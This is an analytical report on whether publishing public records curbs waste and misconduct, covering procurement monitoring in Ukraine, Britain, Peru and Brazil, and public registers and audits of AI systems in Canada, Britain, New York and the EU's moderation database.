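Some of these savings are more certain than others. A price cut that matches the monitors' calculation is good evidence that they caused it. But at a National Guard institute, the monitors calculated an overpayment of UAH 2.6 million and the parties later reduced the contract by UAH 8.1 million, so something else probably contributed. A technical university in Vinnytsia rejected the monitors' figures and then never signed the contract. DOZORRO describes this as UAH 10.6 million saved, though the university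 still lacks the insulation it wanted to buy. A criminal investigation into money the state has already paid does not itself recover any of it.

What buyers do with a contract is a better test than how they reply to monitors, because officials may dislike admitting that a campaign group was right. A school in Pavlohrad told DOZORRO that its price comparison was inappropriate and its sources questionable, but ended the contract within days. A diagnostic centre in Kyiv simply forwarded DOZORRO's letter to the builder. After payments began, DOZORRO went to the prosecutor's office, which opened a case in December. The centre reduced the contract that same month.

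The monitors also seem to have become more selective. The earlier network registered about 800 tenders a month. In December 2025 the monitors studied 84 purchases, worth UAH 8.8 billion, and found violations in 46, most of them likely overpayments. A specific claim, such as one about the price of concrete, is easier for a buyer to act on than a general warning sign, and harder to dismiss if a prosecutor asks about it later.

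DOZORRO still depends on what Prozorro publishes and on who pays for the monitoring. Some wartime contracts omit details such as the location of the work. Foreign donors, including the American, British and European aid programmes, have funded much of the monitoring. A decade of openness has not produced a competitive market. In 2025 only 39% of competitive purchases drew two or more bids, though the war makes it hard to know what the share would otherwise have been.

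Firms that lost tenders filed 9,750 complaints with Ukraine's competition authority in 2025. Unlike a letter from a campaign group, these complaints require a ruling. The authority had only 6 of the 10 commissioners that the law provides for, so its capacity to handle them is limited.

### Britain's pandemic contracts

The British government promised in 2011 to publish all new contracts and tenders worth more than £10,000, according to The Living Library. When the pandemic began in 2020, officials bought masks, gowns and gloves in a hurry, often without any competition. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that by November 10 officials had still not published the details of more than half of the contracts worth over £25,000 that they had awarded by the end of July. In February 2021 the High Court ruled that the health secretary had acted unlawfully by failing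 to publish award notices within 30 days.

Once published, the notices listed the winners and usually the price. Reporters and campaigners could check the names against the public register of companies to spot unlikely suppliers. PestFix, for example, was a small pest-control business, and PPE Medpro was only weeks old when it won contracts worth more than £200 million. In 2021 Transparency International UK used published data to identify 73 pandemic contracts, worth £3.7 billion in total, with at least one warning sign of corruption.

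But a contract notice could not show how an unlikely supplier had come to the government's attention. Leaked documents and then the National Audit Office's report of November 2020 revealed a "high-priority lane" for firms recommended by ministers, members of Parliament and senior officials. About one in ten suppliers in this lane won a contract, compared with fewer than one in a hundred outside it. The auditors could calculate these rates because they could see internal records, including records on rejected firms. The government did not name the firms in the lane until November 2021.

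The Good Law Project, a campaign group, challenged several of the contracts in court. Government papers disclosed in that case in August 2020 showed that the health service would not use 50 million masks from a supplier called Ayanda Capital, because their ear loops might not hold them tightly enough against the face. The published contract gave the price of the order, but readers could not have learned from it that the masks were unsuitable.

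The most damaging revelation about PPE Medpro came from leaked bank documents. In November 2022, the Guardian reported that the documents indicated £29 million from the company's profits had gone to a trust that benefited Michelle Mone, a Conservative peer, and her children. Mone denies wrongdoing. Public records had made the company look suspicious two years earlier, but they could not show where the money went.

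The consequences were slow and partial. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by giving PestFix and Ayanda priority treatment. It granted no remedy, because it thought both firms would probably have won contracts anyway. In October 2025 the court ordered PPE Medpro to repay about £122 million for surgical gowns that did not meet the contract's sterility requirements. The government brought that case after its own inspectors rejected the gowns. The company had moved to appoint administrators the day before the ruling, so the state may recover little of the money.

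The table sets the three cases side by side.

| Step | Slovakia | Ukraine | Britain's pandemic contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Contracts take effect only once online; some lack key facts, and exemptions have grown | Tenders, bids, contracts and changes, often in time to alter a purchase | Notices after award, many of them late |
| Readers | 11% of adults had ever looked by 2015; 8% had looked in the past year | More than 100,000 monthly users; about 25 groups did the monitoring | Journalists and campaign groups |
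| Findings | Overpriced scanners and luxury purchases; no overall count | Violations in 30,014 tenders over three years | Unlikely suppliers from notices; the priority lane, unusable masks and hidden profits from leaks, lawsuits and auditors |
| Corrections | Some cancelled contracts; no overall count | 4,215 tenders fixed (14%); about UAH 1.4 billion saved in the year to November 2025 | An order to repay £122 million, in a case the government brought itself |
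| Punishment | Rare before the arrests of 2020, which owed much to the response to a journalist's murder | Of 41 criminal cases opened in 2023, 2 had reached court by spring 2024 | The court ruled the priority lane unlawful but granted no remedy |

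## Whether publication changes conduct without an organised watcher

DOZORRO can identify contracts that buyers cut after receiving its letters. Deterrence is harder to document, since nobody can identify the overpriced contracts that officials decided not to sign because strangers might read them. Researchers who look for deterrence mostly measure bidding and costs, which governments record, because bribes go unrecorded.

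### Publishing with nobody assigned to read

The most direct test is *Measuring the benefits of open contracting* (Adam, Fazekas and Tóth, 2020), which studied reforms in Mexico, Paraguay and Slovakia. It matched contracts from shortly before each reform with later contracts of similar value and type, then compared the two groups. The reforms came with little training or publicity, so the researchers regard the results as the effect of publication largely by itself. They found no consistent short-term effect large enough to matter for policy. Supporters of open contracting, including the Open Contracting Partnership and Hivos, helped to pay for the study and would have hoped for a different result.

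The Mexican and Paraguayan reforms were modest, since both governments already published purchasing data and mainly moved it into a standard format on a better website. In Mexico, the share of contracts with a single bidder rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, even though the average number of bids also rose. Tenders that were already competitive may have attracted more firms while others attracted fewer. The estimates use between 11,000 and 20,000 contracts, but they cover only three months on either side of the change, and a federal election took place around the same time. About a fifth of Mexican contracts had no record of how many firms bid.

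Paraguay's data were better and covered a year on either side of the new website's launch. Across roughly 7,700 matched tenders, the share with no more bidders than winners went from 48% to 50%. This is weak evidence of any effect, and the figure itself is unreliable because buyers there do not have to record losing bids. Buyers did start giving firms about eight days longer to prepare their bids. The national purchasing agency suggested that the cause might be a new electronic complaints system, through which firms could object to a tender. If so, officials were responding to firms that had a grievance and a way to pursue it, and the website may have had little effect on the extra time.

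Slovakia made a much bigger change in 2011, when it began requiring buyers to publish their contracts. Before then, they had to publish only a report on each tender. Adam and colleagues analysed the Slovak contracts in two ways and got different answers.

| | Broad sample | Narrow sample |
|---|---|---|
| What it leaves out | Contracts with no close match | Also tenders under €30,000 and buyers that appear only after the reform |
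| Change in single bidding | Down 4.6 points (could be chance) | Down 19.7 points (unlikely to be chance) |
| Contracts behind that estimate | 614 | 256 |
| Change in average number of bids | Up 1.1 | Up 2.0 |
| Change in use of non-open procedures, which limit who may bid | Down 16.1 points (unlikely to be chance) | Down 6.8 points (could be chance) |

The samples disagree partly because Slovakia changed its purchasing law in April 2011, three months after it began publishing contracts. The new law lowered the minimum value at which it applied from €120,000 to €20,000 for building work, and from €30,000 to €10,000 for goods and services. It also applied to more public bodies. The records from after the reform therefore include many small purchases, and many buyers, that the old law would not have covered. If those purchases drew few bids, they would have hidden an improvement among the other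 buyers.

The narrow sample is meant to exclude them and compare like with like, but it also drops any buyer that merely changed its name, and its €30,000 cut-off lets in some building contracts that the old law had not covered. The sample is also small. Calculating back from the published significance tests gives a plausible range for the true change in single bidding, from a fall of 36 points to a fall of 3. For the broad sample, the range runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 6. These ranges overlap, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

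The larger problem, which neither sample can address, is that much else changed for the same buyers at the same time. The April law made electronic auctions compulsory for the largest contracts and required buyers to justify every condition they set for bidders. A new government with a strong transparency agenda had taken office in July 2010, and public bodies had replaced hundreds of officials. A purchasing office that behaved better in 2011 may have done so because it had different staff. The fall of 19.7 points is therefore poor evidence that publication cleaned up Slovak purchasing.

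A one-year comparison would also miss effects that take longer to appear. Journalists and firms need time to learn what a new register contains, and officials need time to discover whether anyone is using it. Adam and colleagues can fairly say that publication brought no quick, general improvement in these countries, but they cannot rule out a gradual one.

### Making old records easier to search

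A different kind of test came in July 2015, when the European Union released its past notices of larger public contracts as files that people could download in bulk and analyse. Anyone had long been able to read the notices one at a time on Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's official website for such contracts.

Duguay, Rauter and Samuels (2023), in *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement*, took advantage of the fact that EU publication rules apply only above certain contract sizes. They compared what happened to contracts above and below those sizes, a method called difference-in-differences:

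estimated effect = (change in larger contracts) − (change in smaller contracts)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

After the release, officials became more likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding, in which any qualified firm can compete. Those contracts also became more likely to need costly modifications later. Duguay and colleagues think the two results are connected, because an official who has to use open bidding has less freedom to choose a builder known from experience to be reliable and may end up with a cheaper, unreliable one.

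A 2019 draft of the study gives more detail, which the procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells discusses in *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*. In the draft, the chance of a modification rose by 2.9 percentage points, mainly because of suppliers new to government work. Officials also became 38% more likely to choose a winner on price alone, and contracts awarded that way performed significantly worse. Contract values fell by about 8%, a figure the Open Contracting Partnership cites on its page of evidence for open contracting. But a lower price at signing is a poor measure of savings if the buyer pays for changes later.

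It is doubtful that publication alone caused the rise in open bidding. The rise varied between places in a way that is consistent with closer scrutiny by campaign groups and investigative journalists, and with learning by national regulators. The release seems to have helped existing watchers. In the draft, the rise was concentrated in countries whose institutions were bad at monitoring officials, so Sanchez-Graells suggests that strong institutions might be an alternative to open data.

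The main weakness is the data, because buyers fill in the notices themselves and do it inconsistently. Another is timing, because member states were putting the EU's 2014 purchasing rules into national law during the same period. *The Effect of the 2014 EU Public Procurement Directives on Tender Outcomes*, a student thesis, adapts the same method to estimate the effect of those rules, so estimates from it could easily mix the effects of the two changes. The 2019 draft found that the new rules discouraged open bidding, so they probably do not explain its rise, though they might explain some of the modifications.

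### Information that arrives in time to bid

Rival firms can act on a tender notice without help, but only while bidding is open. *Lights on the shadows of public procurement* (Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared early and late publication in more than 3.5 million European government contracts from 2006 to 2015.

In Open Contracting Partnership's *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions*, researchers counted how many useful facts the buyer had published about each contract before the award and how many afterwards. The first count included the criteria for choosing a winner, the expected length of the contract and a precise description of the product. The second included the winner's name, the final value and any subcontracting. They found that each additional fact went with a fall of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in single bidding. Facts published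 before the award accounted for this fall, and those published afterwards had no significant effect.

Contracts with one bidder cost 7.1% more on average than contracts with several. From this, the researchers estimated that if buyers published five more of the ten facts, single bidding would fall by 2 to 3.5 percentage points and the average contract would become 0.14–0.25% cheaper, saving €3.6–6.3 billion a year across the EU. The estimate is generous because publishing five more facts would be an enormous improvement, and because it assumes that the whole price difference comes from the lack of competition, when some contracts may draw one bidder because the work is difficult and therefore expensive.

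The study also does not rely on a reform or random assignment. A conscientious buyer probably fills in the notice properly and also looks for bidders, while a corrupt one does neither, so complete notices and competition could go together even if the notices had no effect. The comparison between early and late information is also a little unfair, because publishing the winner's name cannot bring another bidder into a finished contest. It could affect that contest only if officials had worried in advance about how the result would look. The study therefore gives some evidence against that kind of deterrence, but it does not show that late publication is useless for recovering money or punishing anyone.

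Still, it fits the Paraguayan complaints system and what happened in Ukraine, where monitors could often object before the state had spent the money. The equivalent for an AI model would be to publish test results while the developer can still delay the release.

Even here, the public seems to matter indirectly. Early information had a larger effect in regions where more people told pollsters they would vote for another party if their own were caught in a major corruption case. Firms do the detailed reading, but officials may take them more seriously where voters are more willing to abandon a party over corruption.

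### Telling officials that somebody is watching

Other studies test the effect of adding a watcher when records are already public. The best known is an experiment in Peru by Lagunes (2019), in *Guardians of Accountability*.

Peru's state auditor, the Comptroller General's Office, runs a website called INFObras, where local governments have to report the cost and progress of public works. In 2015 the housing ministry helped pay for roads, pavements, markets and sports courts in 200 districts. The auditor sent all 200 a letter reminding them to register their projects on the site. Lagunes then randomly divided the districts into two equal groups, one of which received nothing more.

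The other group received four letters over fourteen months. The first came from Proética, a Peruvian anti-corruption organisation. It addressed the mayor by name, identified a project, and said Proética was monitoring the project and would share the results with the auditor and the public. The auditor then wrote to confirm that it was working with Proética. A year later Proética sent a reminder, in some cases listing irregularities it had found and enclosing a recent satellite photograph of the site. The auditor sent the last letter that December.

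Lagunes had usable data for 196 districts. Projects in the districts that received the letters cost about 297,900 soles ($91,000) less, a reduction of 15.05%. Nearly two years after the first letter, officials had completed 85.41% of the monitored projects and 87.23% of the others, so the scrutiny did not noticeably slow the work. Kamur, in *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru*, notes that the experiment cost at most $130,000 and appears to have saved nearly $9 million.

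These results are encouraging but fragile. The random draw happened to give the unmonitored group bigger projects, with average budgets of 3.15 million soles against 2.44 million for the monitored group. The simple difference in final costs, 455,370 soles, is smaller than that initial gap, so it means little by itself. Lagunes's 15% figure adjusts for the budgets and other differences. When Lagunes adjusted only for the features on which the groups differed, or left out one especially expensive project, the saving was no longer statistically significant. The estimate has also changed since an earlier account, IGC's *Guardians of accountability*, which put the saving at $75,000 per project. *Scaling Up*, a later book chapter, reports the same pattern of lower costs and similar completion.

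The district governments reported the costs themselves, and officials who know that an auditor is reading have a reason to report lower numbers. Lagunes found a similar saving in finance ministry data, visited 21 projects and checked others by satellite, which makes outright fabrication less likely. But satellite images can confirm that a road exists, not what it cost. Lagunes also did not compare the quality of the finished works, so some of the saving could have come from poorer construction, such as thinner concrete.

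Officials might also have moved their padding to projects that Proética was not watching. Something like this happened after the World Bank tightened the rules on projects it funded in 2003, when buyers shifted towards less competitive kinds of tender that the new rules did not cover. Lagunes found that 52 unmonitored projects in the districts that had received letters cost about as much as the monitored ones. This is some evidence against displacement, but it is slightly odd, because if the letters made the monitored projects cheaper, the unmonitored ones should have cost more than them, unless the letters made officials more careful with everything.

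### The campaign group or the auditor

Both groups of Peruvian districts had their projects on the same public website, and officials in both had received the same reminder to post them. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of telling officials that particular people are reading and may report them. It cannot measure the effect of the website, because no district kept its records private. But if the 15% saving is real, publication alone had left a good deal of waste that a watcher could remove.

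The experiment's design cannot separate the campaign group's effect from the auditor's, because every district that heard from Proética also heard from the auditor. Lagunes says the experiment tested monitoring and the risk of punishment together. Mayors may have feared embarrassment in the press, or they may have ignored Proética and cut costs when the auditor's letter arrived three weeks later.

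To tell these apart, Lagunes would have needed four groups of districts: one that received no letters from either organisation, one that received them from Proética alone, one from the auditor alone, and one from both. With 200 districts, each group would have had 50, and the margin of error on a comparison between any two would have been about 40% wider than with groups of 100. The experiment could only just detect a 15% saving with groups of 100, so it would probably have missed that saving with groups of 50.

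Lagunes combined them because of an earlier experiment in the Mexican city of Querétaro. In that experiment, Lagunes reviewed two random selections of building permit applications, telling the officials handling them about the first review and keeping the second secret as a comparison. Officials became stricter and more careful with the applications they knew were under review, but only when they also risked punishment from their superior.

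An experiment in Afghanistan suggests the opposite. *Digital Government and Corruption* (Pierri and Lafuente, 2020) summarises the experiment, in which Berman and colleagues studied 22 roads linking 77 villages. On most of the roads, the campaign group Integrity Watch Afghanistan recruited local people to monitor the construction. Engineers later judged those roads to be better built, even near villages where nobody had been monitoring. Word of the volunteers' findings seems to have spread through the villages, where it could set off protests, although no national auditor backed the volunteers. The comparison group had only five roads, so a couple of unusually bad ones could have produced much of the difference.

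The two experiments are easier to reconcile if protest counts as a form of punishment. An official in Querétaro had nothing to fear from a researcher, but a builder in an Afghan village might have had good reason to worry about protests by the neighbours. On this reading, a watcher needs some way to punish bad conduct, and a state audit is one of several.

### Trained groups and individual volunteers

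Brazil offers a rough comparison between organised and unorganised watchers. From 2017 to 2019 the campaign group Transparência Brasil ran Obra Transparente, a project that helped 21 local groups monitor the construction of schools and nurseries. The project trained 270 people, with support from a federal oversight agency, and gave them lawyers and engineers to consult. The volunteers compared the building sites with the plans and wrote to town halls about what they found.

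Galdino, Vaz Mondo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Civil Society Organizations Improve Public Service Delivery?*, compared those 21 towns with others in the same five states, using six snapshots of about 3,500 projects between 2015 and 2023. With the same kind of subtraction as the European study, they estimate that monitoring raised the share of completed projects by about 8 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 15).

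That average combines very different results. The estimated effect was 2 points when monitoring began, 4 points in August 2019, just after the project ended, and 18 points in October 2023. Either of the first two could be chance. Without the last snapshot, the published completion rates imply an average effect of about 3 points. A delay makes sense because a school takes at least nine months to build. But most of the gain appeared in the four years after the project ended, a period that included the pandemic.

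The monitored towns also started far behind, with 31% of their projects complete in March 2018 against 57% elsewhere. By October 2023 the figures were 79% and 87%. Each group completed just under 70% of the projects that had been unfinished in 2018, so a good part of the 18 points may reflect only that the monitored towns had more left to finish. Monitoring may still have helped slow towns reach a normal pace, since in the two and a half years before March 2018 the monitored towns had finished only 17% of their outstanding projects, against 23% elsewhere.

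There are other reasons for caution. The 21 towns were not chosen at random, and they were larger and richer than the rest. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the towns, chance alone produced such a result 7.3% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. One author works for Transparência Brasil.

In Taubaté, one persistent volunteer monitored four construction projects and sent the town detailed complaints about leaking roofs and missing workers. The builders finished all four, late but at the agreed price. Across the 21 towns, builders delivered only 25 of 135 planned works by the end of the monitoring project. In Araucária, the monitoring project's engineers decided that retaining walls in the plans for three nurseries were unnecessary. When the town rejected their advice, the engineers went to the federal audit court, which recommended a new tender. The cost of the walls fell by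 74%, from about $420,000 to $111,000. The saving was larger than the $220,000 grant that paid for the whole monitoring project.

As in Peru, it is hard to say whether the campaigners or the auditors deserve the credit. The local groups had a policy of not going to the press when they found a problem, so public embarrassment probably played a small part. They mostly kept contacting officials until somebody answered.

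An earlier Brazilian project tried to do without such groups. Its mobile phone app, Tá de Pé, let individual citizens send in information about school building sites. Independent engineers could review it, and the organisers contacted mayors about delays. Freire, Galdino and Mignozzetti tested the project in a field experiment and found no effect on construction. Pierri and Lafuente recount that politicians did not respond to individual requests.

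Galdino and colleagues attribute the difference to organisation. They explain the weak results of village monitoring in Indonesia the same way, since the people at those meetings were not trained or organised. This is plausible, but the two Brazilian projects also differed in their towns, methods and amount of expert help. The app was tested more strictly too, and a randomised trial of the trained groups might have found a smaller effect.

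Training citizens can also backfire. Sexton (2017), in *The Perverse Effects of Civic Education*, ran an experiment in Peru in which villagers attended workshops on how local government worked. Afterwards, they took less part in public budget meetings and became more supportive of protest. According to Pierri and Lafuente, the municipalities also spent a smaller share of their budgets. People who learned how badly their government was performing may have decided that its meetings were a waste of time.

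Peru's auditor has since tried organising volunteers itself. Its citizen monitors take a short course, pass an exam and visit building sites in pairs, and their reports can lead to a full audit. Most monitors are university-educated and come from towns, although about two thirds of the eligible projects are in rural districts. The scheme covers projects with budgets below 10 million soles, about $3 million. Pierri and Lafuente therefore compared projects just below that limit with projects just above it, because the two groups should be similar in most other ways.

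Pierri and Lafuente report that the scheme reduced cost overruns by 9% on projects that governments contracted out to building firms. This seems to mean nine percentage points, since they measure overruns as a share of the original budget. They found no effect on projects that governments built themselves, and none on delays. The estimate relies on 1,540 projects near the limit and only narrowly passes the usual test of significance. They also chose to test the contracted-out projects separately after seeing that the graphs looked more promising for them.

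A more serious difficulty is that in 2019 the monitors visited only 877 of about 325,000 eligible projects, or fewer than three in every thousand. The study concentrates on districts that had at least one visit, where the rate was higher, but the monitors would still have needed a very large effect on the projects they saw to shift the average by nine points. Fear of a visit could explain the shift, but Pierri and Lafuente argue that officials could not have known about the visits in advance. Some other difference between projects on either side of the limit may be responsible.

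Pierri and Lafuente call their analysis preliminary and propose a randomised trial of three versions of the scheme: the current version, one that recruits people who will use the finished works, and one with a better questionnaire. The trial would show which volunteers and methods work best, but not whether volunteers have any effect beyond that of a letter from the auditor.

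## Public records of AI systems in use

Several governments now publish records of the AI systems they use, or make companies publish information about theirs. Someone who doubts one of these records usually has nothing else to check, whereas a Peruvian volunteer who doubts a town hall's progress report can go and look at the road. The contents of an AI record, and who decides them, therefore matter a great deal.

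### Government registers

Canada's federal government released its first AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. The government said the register would reduce duplicated work and help departments find ways to be more efficient. The contents of the entries largely reflect this aim.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined every entry. They counted the answers in the fixed fields, such as who uses the system, who built it and whether it is finished. They then coded what the written descriptions revealed about the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the judgment left to staff. They did not test any of the systems. One researcher did the first round of coding and the group settled disagreements by discussion, without measuring how often they agreed. Their counts from the fixed fields are therefore more reliable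 than their judgments about the descriptions.

About 86% of the systems are tools for government employees, such as chatbots that search internal documents. At the time of the study, 44% were still in development and 39% were in use. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. Most entries describe what the tool does and how much time it should save, but few explain how staff learn to recognise its mistakes, and many do not mention mistakes at all.

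One entry describes Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The system draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other in the register. The entry gives almost no detail on how officers treat a flag, so a traveller could not tell whether an officer may ignore a match or whether it triggers compulsory screening. A journalist would at least learn the system's name and could use it to write a precise freedom of information request.

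The most serious gap is Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. It has drawn wide criticism, but no system of that name appears in the register. Das and colleagues say it may be listed under another name. They noticed its absence only because Chinook was already well known, so the same check would miss a system that nobody outside the government has heard of. Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and a reader cannot tell whether the ones missing from the register have no AI or have not reported it.

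Canada also requires departments to assess the likely effects of automated decision systems and publish the results. Das and colleagues cite a separate count by researchers at Western University, which found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, though some of those tools may not have needed one. Das and colleagues do not describe any system that a department changed because of the register, which is unsurprising because the register was only a few months old.

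Britain has had longer to produce results. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool, dates from the beginning of 2022. In February 2024 the government announced that central government would have to use it (UK government, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, 2024). According to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Murray, *Government Departments*, 2026), the requirement applies to tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public." Many of the office tools in Canada's register would fall outside that definition, so the two countries' totals are not comparable.

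The British requirement did very little at first. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that departments were failing to list their AI systems. Only two more records had appeared so far that year, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, admitted to the newspaper that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about its algorithms. Within weeks the government released new records and rules on which tools departments had to cover. Officials had already said that more records were due shortly, so the article may only have sped up their release. Still, outsiders noticed a problem and the government responded, and noticing it took no technical skill because the list was obviously too short.

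The register then grew quickly. It held 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By April 2026 it held 125, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* has the highest available count, an undated 136 records from 73 public bodies.

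According to the OECD page, Britain met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the tools that departments had identified by March that year as covered by the rules. The target excluded the public bodies attached to those departments. It also relied on officials to identify their own tools, so meeting it does not prove that the register is complete.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that the government evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust in March 2026. Trust is a strange measure for a register that is supposed to help people find faults, because a record that exposed a bad tool ought to make readers trust the government less. A more informative measure would be the number of tools that departments changed or dropped after somebody read the record.

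### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to private employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

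impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and keep using the tool, though it might then face a case under other discrimination laws.

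Five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024) reported in *Null Compliance* what job seekers could find. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this is mass disobedience, though it looks like it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this test, and two companies could use identical software while only one had to publish anything. A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance."

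Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with bad results would help the people bringing one. The audits employers publish are therefore likely to be more flattering than those they withhold. In the reports Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

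*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of these audits. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination. The researchers spent hundreds of hours searching, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

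More than half of the 116 audits (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier and more flattering figure, since each audit contains many ratios. But Gerchick and colleagues argue that even the good ratios may be wrong, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they worked out the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had if all x of the unidentified applicants belonged to it:

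lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Suppose that 50 more people in the example above had not given their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool instead advanced all 50 women, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

When the researchers applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where the missing applicants all belong to one group. That is unlikely, so they also tried assuming that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, and the figure fell to 28%. The audits therefore leave a wide range of possible answers about whether a particular tool discriminates.

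About 16% of the reports used test data instead of results from real applicants. In some of these, the auditors generated applicants' scores at random, so the audits revealed little about the tool. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, so the published figures may include few or none of its own applicants.

#### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints but received very few, perhaps partly because of a faulty hotline. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 line, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased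 risk for employers* (2026).

The department had also reviewed 32 audits that companies had posted, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. This is the best evidence that the published records contain faults a competent reader can find. It also shows that official review does not guarantee that those faults are found. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, as it was supposed to.

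The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and asking employers to demonstrate their tools. It is less clear whether this has affected employers. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* still warned employers not to take comfort from the lack of visible enforcement.

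Other states have not copied New York's requirement to publish audits. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but only requires employers to give applicants and employees written notice of the tool, its purpose and the personal data it analyses. This notice is more useful to a job applicant than a table of ratios on a corporate website, but it gives researchers nothing to collect and compare.

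### The European database of moderation decisions

The largest set of records concerns what social media companies remove or restrict. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that takes down a post or limits its reach must give a reason and send a statement of it to a public database, which opened in September 2023. Software makes many of these decisions. In the second half of 2025, 91% of TikTok's statements recorded fully automated moderation.

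Each statement gives details such as the kind of content, the rule it broke and whether software was involved. It does not include the post or identify the user. This protects people's privacy, but readers can only count the millions of decisions, not judge whether any one of them was right.

Academics have been the database's most visible users. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covered all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and found that they often conflicted with the platforms' own transparency reports. *Trading nuance for scale*, based on 439 million statements from the first four months, was more favourable, concluding that the database gave researchers and campaign groups a useful new tool despite its shortcomings. In *Big data, small answers*, Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025) tested the database against its three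 legal aims of transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content, and judged that it fell short.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from the eight months around the 2024 European Parliament elections. The platforms had told regulators about special measures to protect the elections. TikTok, for instance, said it had created new automatic ones. If these measures had changed what the platforms removed, the number or type of statements should have shifted around the vote, but the researchers found no meaningful change. They could not tell whether the platforms had done little or the database was too crude to register their actions, so they could not establish whether the companies had kept their word.

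#### What changed after the early studies

The European Commission, which runs the database, responded to these problems by requiring platforms to use standard templates for their periodic reports from July 2025 and adjusting the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) describes these changes as a response to limitations that earlier research had identified. Of the official actions on the database, this one is the easiest to connect with the researchers who had been reading it.

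They then checked whether it had worked, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 and the first reports in the new format. The two sources should agree on how many times a platform acted on its own initiative against content that broke its terms. For some platforms they were nowhere near each other:

| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's own report (millions) |
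|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 | 29.95 |

YouTube's report contained more than 170 times as many of these actions as the database did. Snapchat's error was in the opposite direction. Its statements showed 1.76 million actions that followed a notice from a user or organisation about illegal content, while its report showed fewer than 3,000.

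The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay," but X sent none on 52 of the 184 days, and half of its statements arrived a month or more after the decision. X also marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, even though many came almost instantly after the user posted. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated.

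The new reports have to include figures on how well the moderation software works, and these can be just as puzzling. YouTube reported that its software was 99% accurate on users' content but had a recall of 0.0015, so it caught about 15 of every 10,000 items that broke the rules. Both figures could be correct, because software that lets almost everything through is right most of the time if most posts are harmless. But YouTube reported nearly perfect recall for advertisements, so it may have calculated the two recall figures differently or made a mistake.

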